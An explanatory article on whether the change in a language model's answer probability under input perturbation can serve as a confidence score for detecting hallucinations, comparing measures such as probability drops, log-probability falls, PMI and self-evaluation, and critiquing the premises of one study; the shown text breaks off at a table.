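# Sensitivity to input perturbation as a measure of confidence in language model answers

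## What a confidence score is and what it means to perturb an input

Sensitivity to input perturbation is a proposed way to judge how much to trust a language model's answer. Systems such as ChatGPT produce false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who cannot check everything needs another way to tell which are likely to be wrong. A confidence score is any number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. One way to get such a number is to disturb the model's input and measure how the probability of the answer changes. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, took a large change as a sign that the answer is true, while a larger body of work treats it as a sign of doubt. Understanding this disagreement first requires knowing which probability changes and what it measures before the input is disturbed.

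### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$:

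$$\log P(A \mid Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid Q, t_{<j})$$

Here $t_{<j}$ denotes the answer tokens before $t_j$. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.684. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so a long answer scores low because of its length. The usual fix is to divide the sum by $L$, which gives the mean log-probability per token (about −0.127 in the example, equivalent to a probability of 0.88 for each token). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared both scores on multiple-choice questions and found that the plain sum often worked better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

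A score computed from token probabilities gives the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that the text is true. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the capital of France to show why token probabilities do not translate directly into confidence in a meaning. A model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the correct answer is spread over these wordings, so each one can get a low score even though it is true.

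The opposite failure, a high confidence score on a false answer, is more dangerous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of it to the first stage of training, which fits the model to a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn from text what a birthday looks like, but it has little to go on for a date that appears once or never, and it still has to spread its probability over plausible dates. They derive a rough lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training does not necessarily fix the problem, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

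Two of their examples differ in a way that matters for confidence scores. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that no single date had a high probability. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. In the second case, most of the probability must have been on false answers, so checking for a low answer probability would not have revealed the error.

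Models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed only the instructions around them. The model then answered 3% to 14% of those questions incorrectly, and 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty.

### Truth, support and certainty

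A confidence score could track whether the answer is true, whether the supplied text supports it, or how certain the model is, meaning how much of its probability it assigns to that answer. On easy questions the three agree, so there is no need to choose between them.

The same answer can score differently on support, truth and certainty. Suppose a user pastes in a passage that mistakenly puts the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean, when it is in the Indian Ocean, and asks which ocean the trench is part of. Suppose also that the model gives "Pacific Ocean" a probability of 0.55 and "Indian Ocean" 0.40 (the figures are invented). The answer "Pacific Ocean" should get a high score for support because the passage states it, a low score for truth because it is false, and a middling score for certainty because it is only slightly more probable than the alternative. Someone checking a summary against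 its source needs the support score, while someone planning a voyage needs the truth score.

Simhi and colleagues put this question to the model Mistral-7B, which answered "Indian Ocean" under an ordinary prompt and "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt asked for replies grounded in facts and precision.

A supported answer rests on evidence, either in the supplied text or in what the model learned in training. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights, without a passage. A hallucinated answer is fluent but false, or has no support in the evidence. These categories overlap. In the example, "Pacific Ocean" is supported by the passage and also hallucinated, because it is false. Much therefore depends on how a study labels its answers. Kalai and colleagues separate errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the outside world.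 Simhi and colleagues count every answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination. Luo and colleagues also compare with a reference answer, so they label answers by truth, although their argument is about evidence.

### Ranking and calibration

Two common tests of a confidence score are ranking and calibration, and a score can pass either one while failing the other. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 should be correct.

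Take four answers, two right and two wrong, with two different scores for each.

| Answer | Correct? | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.93 | 0.50 |

There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Score X puts the correct answer higher in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.96 would separate right from wrong without a mistake. But X averages 0.96 and only half the answers are right. Taken as probabilities, its values are badly inflated. Score Y has the reverse fault: it claims 50% and gets 50%, which is perfect calibration, but every pair is a tie, and with ties counting half its AUROC is 0.5. It is no use for deciding which answer to check. (Four answers are far too few to measure the calibration of a real system, of course. This is only arithmetic.)

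The fall in an answer's probability under perturbation is not a probability of being right, and it can be negative. The natural test is therefore how well it ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. Converting it into a calibrated probability would require a further step, such as fitting a curve to answers already known to be right or wrong.

A high AUROC can also be misleading, because on a mix of easy and hard questions a method can score well by identifying the hard ones, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored every answer by the difficulty of its question alone. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost perfect calibration.

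### Asking the model about its own answer

An alternative to the raw answer probability is self-evaluation, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced under the name P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question, gives the answer as a "Proposed Answer" and continues: "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is:". The score is the probability of the "True" option as the next token, normally divided by the combined probability of the two options:

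$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

This avoids the problem with "Paris" and "It's Paris", because the verdict is a single token however the answer is worded. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the prompt is a question about the world. Whether the model can answer a question at all is a separate matter, for which they trained another predictor.

In their experiments on models of up to 52 billion parameters, self-evaluation mostly improved with size. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated, with values typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration more than the ranking.

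Results from later tests vary widely. Luo and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.77 on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, got 0.57 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and a model with 3 billion parameters. The most accurate of their five models never ranked its answers best, even when each model used its best scoring method. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that size helps, though the earlier models all came from one family. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for self-evaluation by three models, which is close to guessing.

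Sensitivity to perturbation is sometimes a better measure of confidence than the answer's own probability. In Phalod's experiments, replacing the length-averaged probability with a sensitivity-based score raised the AUROC of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions. On TruthfulQA, the same change lowered the AUROC of the much smaller TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than guessing because wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

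*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures, 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash on trivia questions. There are two reasons for caution. The set-up gave no access to token probabilities, so the models wrote the probability out as a number, and each model made only eight or nine errors on 99 questions. DeepSeek's scores also ranked its answers well but were poorly calibrated, averaging 0.776 while 90.9% of the answers were right.

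Strong models can fail this test badly on unfamiliar material. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), a study of Indian riddles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether its own solutions were right. It answered "Yes" for all the correct ones but labelled only 4.34% of the wrong ones as wrong.

It seems that self-evaluation carries some information on many question sets, but that we can't assume it will on a new one. To address this weakness, Luo and colleagues keep the True/False question but add a perturbation.

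### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, or to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), made to see how the output changes. An evidence-disturbing perturbation removes, replaces or obscures information the answer depends on. A meaning-preserving perturbation should leave the correct answer the same. In the examples below, a user supplies an accurate passage about the Java Trench and asks which ocean the trench is part of, and the model answers "Indian Ocean".

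| Change | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise sentence | "The weather was mild that week" after the answer | evidence-disturbing by intention |
| Paraphrase | "In which ocean does the Java Trench lie?" | meaning-preserving |
| Deleted passage | the question on its own, without the passage | evidence-disturbing |
| Replaced name | "Puerto Rico Trench" for "Java Trench" in the question | evidence-disturbing |
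| Random noise | small random numbers added to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) or to later activations | evidence-disturbing if strong enough |

The noise sentence is hard to classify. Luo and colleagues instruct the model to write a sentence, which they call a noise prompt, that changes the tone without contradicting the meaning of the preceding text. Its wording suggests a meaning-preserving change, but the table lists it with the evidence-disturbing changes because their argument requires it to obscure the evidence behind the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, does this. A small amount of random noise leaves the question intact, but enough of it makes the question unrecoverable.

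Scores also change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other, equivalent ways. The score shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8 because of the wording alone. Xia and colleagues tried ten phrasings of the instructions on eleven models and found a similar spread for self-evaluation, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.07 on two question sets. A drop of that size after a perturbation may therefore have nothing to do with evidence.

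The probability drop is the probability of a fixed answer, or of the judgement that it is true, before the perturbation minus the same probability after it. On the sensitivity reading, a large change indicates that the answer is supported, because an answer that rests on evidence can lose probability when that evidence is disturbed. The stability reading instead treats a small change as a sign of a confident and probably correct answer, because a confident model should keep its answer when the input changes.

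## Ways to measure the fall in an answer's probability

Both readings require measuring how much an answer's probability falls when the input changes, and researchers do this in several ways. The choice of formula matters because two formulas can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

### Differences and ratios

Luo and colleagues read the probability of "True" twice, once with the ordinary True/False question $T$ and once with a noise prompt $N$ inserted before it, and take the absolute difference:

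$$\Delta P = \left|P(\text{True} \mid Q, A, T) - P(\text{True} \mid Q, A, N, T)\right|$$

One stated reason for subtracting is that a model's biases should affect both terms similarly and partly cancel. This works for a constant bias, such as overstating the probability of "True" by 0.1 in both conditions, because the 0.1 disappears. But if the model's probabilities are half what they should be in both conditions, the difference is halved too.

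The absolute value discards the direction of the change. Luo and colleagues expect a true answer to lose probability, but an answer that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 gets the same score, 0.30, as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If sensitivity is taken as a measure of confidence, the rise would count as a sign of support even though the answer did not lose probability.

The signed fall in log-probability keeps the direction. With $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the perturbed one:

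$$S = \log P(A \mid x) - \log P(A \mid x')$$

The fall is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall of 0.5 nats means that the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 1.65, and a rise gives a negative score. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, use this measure on physics problems in which only an irrelevant detail changes. They compare three edited versions with a base version and keep the largest fall. An extra edit can raise that maximum but never lower it, so scores from different numbers of edits are not comparable. They also score the correct answer, which they know in advance, whereas a confidence score has to use the answer the model gave.

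Taking logarithms can reverse a ranking, as two invented answers show.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Probability after | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fall in log-probability (nats) | 0.41 | 1.39 |

Answer A lost more probability, but answer B's probability fell by a larger factor (4 against 1.5). The sensitivity reading treats a larger fall as a sign of better support, so A is the better-supported answer if we measure the difference in probability. If we measure the fall in log probability, the better-supported answer is B, which had a low probability to begin with.

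At very low probabilities, a large fall in log-probability can correspond to almost no fall in probability. In one physics problem about torque, the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer fell from −45.5 to −55.6 when an irrelevant number changed. That is a fall of about 10 nats, or a factor of roughly 23,000, but the probability started at about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so the plain difference is practically zero.

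### The ceiling set by the starting probability

Write $p_0$ for the probability before the perturbation and $p_1$ for the probability after it. Since $p_1$ cannot be negative,

$$p_0 - p_1 \le p_0$$

Suppose answer A starts with a probability of 0.90 and answer B with 0.20. If A falls to 0.60, it loses 0.30 but keeps two thirds of its probability. B can't lose more than 0.20, even if the perturbation destroys all the evidence for it.

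A raw drop therefore partly reflects the initial confidence. Suppose a noise prompt removes the same fraction $f$ of every answer's probability, whether or not the answer has any support. Each drop is then $f \times p_0$, so ranking answers by their drop gives the same order, and the same AUROC, as ranking them by $p_0$. In that case the perturbation adds no information. The absolute difference has a higher limit, because an answer that starts at 0.20 can fall by at most 0.20 but can rise by up to 0.80.

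The simplest control is to divide the drop by $p_0$, which gives the share of the probability that the answer lost: 33% for A and 75% for B. This ranks answers in the same order as the log fall, because

$$S = -\log\left(1 - \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0}\right)$$

Dividing by $p_0$ treats zero as the floor for every answer, but a model may give an answer a good deal of probability with no evidence at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, met this problem with a classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It predicted "no attack" even for an empty input, so deleting words hardly lowered that prediction. They therefore measured how far each prediction fell when they removed the entire input, and divided by that fall:

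$$\text{normalised drop} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{evidence removed}))}{\max(0,\; p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{empty input}))}$$

If answer A had a probability of 0.50 with an empty input, its drop of 0.30 would be 75% of the possible 0.40. On a fact-checking data set, removing the evidence seemed to matter much more for refuted claims than for supported ones. After dividing each drop by the possible drop, the effect was roughly equal for both kinds of claim, so the original difference probably came from the model's default answer. The ratio becomes unstable when the possible drop is close to zero.

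Two predictions with the same starting probability can have different maximum possible drops. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied the average drop as words are removed from a text one at a time. On the same data, the highest achievable average was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. In their toy example, two models both output 1.0 when four features are present. The highest possible average drop is 0.75 for the model that spreads its weight fairly evenly over the features and 0.90 for the one that puts 0.7 on a single feature.

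Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removing words could produce, and this changed which models ranked highest. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders, so for longer texts they search only the most promising ones.

For a confidence score, a more direct control is to compare answers with similar starting probabilities. For example, a researcher can check whether, among answers that start between 0.85 and 0.90, the correct ones fall further than the wrong ones. If there are too few answers for such narrow bands, the researcher can train one classifier to predict correctness from the starting probability alone and another to predict it from the starting probability and the drop, then compare them on new questions. If the second does no better, the drop adds no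 useful information beyond the starting probability.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, made a similar comparison. Adding sensitivity features to a baseline of answer probability and length raised the AUROC by 0.117. The labels marked whether the supplied documents supported the content, so the gain may not carry over to predicting whether it is true.

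### The log-likelihood gap

For an answer of several tokens, the log-likelihood gap compares the mean log-probability per token with and without a supplied passage $C$:

$$\text{gap}(A) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left[\log p(t_j \mid C, Q, t_{<j}) - \log p(t_j \mid Q, t_{<j})\right]$$

The average doesn't show where the change occurred, and it dilutes a large fall in a single token. Suppose an answer has nine tokens, and only the name of the ocean depends on the passage. If that token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and the other eight don't change, the average fall in log probability is 1.10 divided by 9, or 0.12. Bouke reduces this dilution by averaging over each sentence separately.

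Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, instead leave out function words and any word that already appears in the question, since these are easy to predict with or without the passage. They also average differently. For each remaining word they take the inverse of its probability, which they call its perplexity, and average these values without the passage ($P_E$) and with it ($P_C$). The score is

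$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-r}} - 1, \qquad r = \log\frac{P_E}{P_C}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, but the averaging does. The paper's example is the answer that David Baker is a "biochemist and computational biologist". A passage about his work on proteins cuts the perplexity of "biochemist" from 4,814 to 264 and that of "computational" from 7,117 to 294, while "biologist" stays near 1.6. This gives $r$ = 3.06 and a score of 0.91, whereas the ordinary mean gap over the same three words is 2.01. "Biologist" lowers the ordinary mean but barely affects an average dominated by two large values. With a passage that describes David Baker as an English footballer, the score drops to −0.94, because that passage makes the answer less probable than it is with no passage.

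When a system supplies several passages, Bouke also removes them one at a time and records the largest resulting drop. With $C \setminus s_k$ for the context without passage $s_k$:

$$\text{drop}(A) = \max_k \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left[\log p(t_j \mid C, Q, t_{<j}) - \log p(t_j \mid C \setminus s_k, Q, t_{<j})\right]$$

This identifies the passage that matters most. It misses evidence that appears twice, since removing either copy leaves the other in place.

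### Pointwise mutual information

Without the division by $L$, the log-likelihood gap is a standard quantity from information theory. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so

$$L \times \text{gap}(A) = \log P(A \mid C, Q) - \log P(A \mid Q) = \log\frac{P(A \mid C, Q)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

The pointwise mutual information between an answer and a passage, given the question, compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

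$$\text{PMI}(A; C \mid Q) = \log\frac{P(A, C \mid Q)}{P(A \mid Q)\,P(C \mid Q)}$$

Since $P(A, C \mid Q) = P(A \mid C, Q)\,P(C \mid Q)$, $P(C \mid Q)$ cancels and leaves the ratio above. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) scores chatbot replies this way, using the conversation so far in place of the question.

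The ratio is how many times more probable the passage makes the answer. If the passage raises the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.60, the ratio is 12, and its logarithm is 2.48 nats. A logarithm of zero means the passage makes no difference. "Pointwise" means the figure is for one answer and one passage, while ordinary mutual information is an average over all possible pairs.

This measure also has a ceiling, but it restricts different answers. The value cannot exceed $-\log P(A \mid Q)$, because no probability exceeds 1. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 without a passage, a passage that names Paris as the capital can add at most about 0.05 nats. A small gap can therefore mean that the passage doesn't support the answer, or that the model's parametric knowledge was already enough.

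The identity also assumes that $P(A \mid Q)$ is the answer's average probability over all the passages that might have come with the question. In practice, researchers run the model without the passage, which may not give that average, so their result is an estimate of the mutual information.

### Changes beyond the answer's own probability

The measures so far follow one answer and ignore what happens to its competitors. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before the perturbation, $P$, with the one after it, $P'$. It measures how far each lies from their average $M$:

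$$\text{JSD}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P'(v)\log\frac{P'(v)}{M(v)}$$

The sums run over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. Bouke computes it at each position of the answer and averages the values.

The divergence doesn't show whether the answer's probability rose or fell, or which tokens' probabilities changed. Suppose a model gives "Indian" 0.6 and "Pacific" 0.4, and after the perturbation gives "Indian" 0.6 and "Atlantic" 0.4. The probability of "Indian" hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.28. For answers A and B in the table, treated as True/False verdicts, the divergence is 0.06 and 0.03, which ranks them in the same order as the plain difference does.

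Bouke points out that removing the source can make an answer more probable when the answer contradicts that source. A signed measure of the change in probability could therefore distinguish contradiction from support, which a divergence cannot do.

Luo and colleagues go a step further and measure the change inside the model. They take its internal representation, a long list of numbers from a middle layer, before and after the noise prompt. A small trained network converts these into vectors $z$ and $\tilde{z}$, and the score is the cosine distance between them:

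$$\text{Disc}(z, \tilde{z}) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot \tilde{z}}{|z|\,|\tilde{z}|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths, so doubling every number in a vector does not change it. It also does not directly measure the answer's probability, since a remark that alters only the tone may shift the representation without changing the probability of "True". Cosine distance ranked answers best of the four distances tested, but the training objective also uses cosine similarity, which may have favoured it.

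### Scoring a fixed answer or generating a new one

All these measures can use a fixed answer. In a procedure called teacher forcing, the program feeds the model the input followed by that answer and reads the probability of each answer token. This takes only one pass through the model because the whole answer is already available.

Comparing an answer's probability with and without a passage takes two passes through the model. Bouke's full method takes $K + 2$ passes for $K$ passages, with one pass for all the passages together, one for none of them, and one for each passage removed. The True/False comparison takes two passes, plus the work of writing the noise prompt.

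Alternatively, the model can answer again after each perturbation, and the new answer can be compared with the original. Generation takes about one pass per token, so five new 40-token answers need about 200 passes, and the passes within each answer must run in sequence. This count overstates the extra computation compared with fixed-answer scoring, because a program that stores earlier results processes only one new token per step. Fixed-answer scoring avoids random variation between samples, but it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

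A second model can supply the missing probabilities. Vankov and colleagues scored ChatGPT's answers with a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The result measures how much the passage helps the small model predict the text, which may differ from how much ChatGPT relied on the passage.

The two approaches also detect different changes. Mishra and colleagues define an answer-flip rate as the share of pairs of versions on which the model's generated answers differ. On the four versions of the torque problem, Qwen answered 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8, so five of the six pairs differed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 8 every time, so its flip rate was zero, even though the probability it assigned to the correct answer, 6.928, fell by a factor of about 7 in one version. The log fall measures that drop, but it doesn't show that Qwen's answer changed to 6.84 in the version where the irrelevant number was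 6.9.

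## Why supported answers might be more sensitive to noise

The argument that Luo and colleagues give for the sensitivity reading concerns the True/False question and comes down to five premises:

1. A correct answer starts with high confidence, meaning that the model gives "True" a high probability.
2. That confidence rests on evidence in the input.
3. A noise prompt obscures the evidence, so the probability of "True" drops sharply.
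4. A hallucinated answer has no strong evidence behind it, so a noise prompt changes little.
5. Taking the difference between the two probabilities cancels biases that affect both.

From their premises, they expect, but don't claim to prove, that some noise prompts change the probability of "True" more for a truthful answer than for a hallucinated one. They extend this by analogy to the model's internal representations, which their detector measures. Each premise has exceptions, some of them common.

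### Confidence before the noise

Many wrong answers also start with high confidence. Besides confident errors on questions that a model can answer, Simhi and colleagues describe uninformed guesses, in which the model is certain but lacks the knowledge. These guesses may come from memorised false information or from plausible invention. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that, on questions a Llama model was able to answer, the model's correct answers also varied widely in certainty.

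The results of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. On TruthfulQA, ranking answers by the probability of "True" gave an AUROC of 0.53 for their Llama model and 0.51 for their Qwen model. Initial confidence was therefore barely higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The argument depends on correct answers starting with high probabilities and wrong ones with low probabilities. But if they do, self-evaluation already separates them without the noise. Luo and colleagues also limit this step to models whose probabilities roughly match the true ones, although they introduced the perturbation because the two often don't match.

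The best reply is to give up the claim about starting confidence. Suppose a right answer and a wrong answer both start at 0.90, but the right answer's confidence comes from evidence and the wrong answer's comes from the model's general tendency to say "True". Noise might then lower the right answer to 0.60 and leave the wrong one at 0.88. In that case, perturbation would help where self-evaluation fails, but only if confident errors don't depend on the input.

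In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) studied errors that a model repeats with confidence. They define such errors partly by their stability, meaning that small random noise in the embeddings barely changes the output probabilities, and they take well-learned facts to be equally stable. If that is right, small random noise barely lowers the probability of either kind of answer, so the drop can't distinguish them.

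One study measured a different reaction to noise, the change in the gradient. The gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment to the model's weights that would make its answer more probable. The researchers expected the gradient to be steady for facts learned from many contexts and easily disrupted by noise for memorised errors. To test this, they sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions that the model answered consistently. A score based on the change in the gradient, with larger changes taken as a sign of error, reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 on two models and three question sets.

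This order is the opposite of the one Luo and colleagues predict, but it doesn't clearly refute their prediction, because a gradient can change a lot while the answer's probability barely changes. The score also multiplies the reaction to noise by the size of the gradient before any noise is added, so some of its success may be unrelated to the perturbation.

### Evidence in the input

Two of the four question sets that Luo and colleagues use, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, come without passages. For example, one TriviaQA question is who became British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour. The input contains an instruction, the question, the proposed answer and the True/False question. Nothing in it states who succeeded Balfour, so a model can only have learned this in training.

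One can reply that the words of the question count as evidence because they retrieve the fact. Without the name "Balfour", the model cannot identify which Prime Minister the question is about. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that single words do have this kind of influence. They gave models questions with two candidate answers, both scientists, and replaced the embedding of one keyword, such as an award or a field of study, with the model's average embedding, leaving the rest of the question unchanged. They then measured how much the gap between the two candidates' mean log-probabilities per token changed.

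| Keyword blanked out | Shift when the model was right | Shift when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 0.438 | 0.427 |
| Education | 0.723 | 0.648 |
| Field | 0.225 | 0.139 |
| Occupation | 0.215 | 0.104 |
| Position held | 0.636 | 0.556 |
| All | 0.500 | 0.453 |

The shift was larger for correct answers in every row, which somewhat supports the sensitivity reading. But the overall difference is about 10%, and wrong answers clearly depended on the question too. Tong and colleagues conclude that a hallucination can't be identified from the size of a keyword's effect alone.

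### What a noise prompt can obscure

Unlike blanking out a keyword, adding a sentence after the answer removes no information. If the added sentence follows Luo and colleagues' instruction to keep the meaning, "Balfour" stays where it was, and in a reading task the whole passage stays intact, so it is hard to see how the addition could hide the evidence.

The position of the sentence makes this harder still. These models process text from left to right, so what they compute for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A sentence placed after the answer can therefore affect only what comes later, including the True/False verdict, and not what the model has already computed about the question, the passage or the answer.

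An extra sentence could still have an effect, because the model draws on all the earlier text to form its verdict, and the sentence might divert some weight from the relevant words. The evidence would still be there but count for less. Luo and colleagues also change the sentence after the model writes it, by training a small network to adjust its embeddings. The training objective has no term for preserving the sentence's meaning. The adjusted noise could therefore be far more disruptive than any stylistic remark, though this makes the original instruction irrelevant to the argument.

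The model may also judge the sentence as part of the answer, because it comes between the proposed answer and the words "Is the proposed answer:". If the probability of "True" falls after "Henry Campbell-Bannerman, or so the story goes", the model may just be responding to the doubtful tone.

### Wrong answers that depend on the input

Luo and colleagues say that confidence in a hallucinated answer is "low or unstable" even before the perturbation, and infer that noise will have little effect on it. The inference makes sense for low confidence, but unstable confidence implies the opposite, since small changes can move an unstable probability a long way.

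*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that kind of instability. The experiment added noise to a model's intermediate layers and measured the entropy of its answers, which is higher when they vary more. Noise alone produced higher entropy for hallucinations than for correct answers. This experiment measured variation among newly generated answers, whereas Luo and colleagues track the verdict on a fixed answer, so the two results could in principle both be true. But if noise keeps replacing a wrong answer with others, that answer's probability can hardly be stable.

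Wrong answers can also rest on real cues in the question. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, yet the model chooses Clapton. They explain that the label's name may be more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text. If so, removing "Warner Bros. Records" should weaken the wrong answer, just as removing "All-Stars" weakens the case for the right one.

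Right and wrong answers are both sensitive, but the probability they lose may shift differently. Tong and colleagues argue that removing the misleading cue behind a wrong answer often leads the model to the right one, whereas removing the key evidence for a right answer tends to leave the model undecided. Their detector therefore blanks out keywords, removes an influential one and repeats the test on the rest. A classifier trained on both rounds reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where a Llama model had been shown to know the facts, and 0.794 on the full set.

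The claim that hallucinated answers barely react to noise is most plausible for errors caused by missing knowledge. Tong and colleagues attribute 37% of errors on TriviaQA, 43% on the full set of scientist questions, and 21% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to this cause. They sorted errors by different rules for different question sets, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but all are below half. When such an answer starts with a low probability, the ceiling effect alone keeps its drop small.

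### Biases that don't cancel

Subtracting one probability from another cancels a bias only if the bias shifts both by the same amount, and a preference for "True" rarely does. Language models compute a raw score for each token and then convert the scores into probabilities, so a preference for one of two options adds a constant to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than to the probability.

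Suppose adding the noise prompt lowers the log-odds of "True" from 1 to 0. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50, a drop of 0.23. If a bias adds 2 to both log-odds, they fall from 3 to 2, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88, a drop of only 0.07. The noise has the same effect on the evidence in both cases, but the measured drop is about two thirds smaller with the bias. Subtracting log-odds instead of probabilities would solve this, because the difference is 1 either way.

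A bias that depends on the noise is harder to remove. An emphatic sentence might make the model more inclined to say "True" and a hesitant one less inclined, whatever the answer. If the same sentence followed every answer, it would at least affect them all in a similar way. But Luo and colleagues have the model write a new sentence for each answer, so one answer may get an emphatic sentence and another a hesitant one. Averaging over several sentences per answer would reduce the problem but would take more passes through the model.

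### How little the conclusion promises

Even if all five premises hold, it follows only that "there exist some noise prompts" with the desired effect, not which ones or how common they are. For example, one noise prompt might lower the truthful answer by 0.20 and the hallucinated one by 0.05, while another lowers them by 0.04 and 0.15. The first prompt is enough to make the conclusion true, but anyone who used the second would see the hallucinated answer fall more.

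Noise prompts that move the truthful answer more than the hallucinated one would probably exist even if noise had no connection with truth. If each prompt were equally likely to move either answer more, the chance that at least one of ten independent prompts would move the truthful answer more would be $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. The chance that at least one would move the hallucinated answer more would be the same. A claim that such a prompt exists is therefore very easy to satisfy and almost impossible to refute, because a prompt nobody has tested yet might satisfy it.

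Luo and colleagues' comparison is also the wrong one for a detector, because it sets a truthful answer against a hallucinated answer to the same question under the same noise prompt. A detector usually sees one answer per question and has to rank it against answers to other questions, which may start from different probabilities and contain different amounts of evidence. This ranking works only if, for a specified way of producing noise, correct answers usually move more than wrong ones across a set of questions. Choosing such noise takes examples already known to be right or wrong, and Luo and colleagues train on 100 of them. Experiments then have to test whether the chosen noise works on new questions.

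### Four hard cases

In the four cases below, whether the answer is true does not match whether it depends on the evidence. The third column gives the drop in probability expected if the noise actually obscures the evidence.

| Case | True? | Expected drop | Sensitivity reading |
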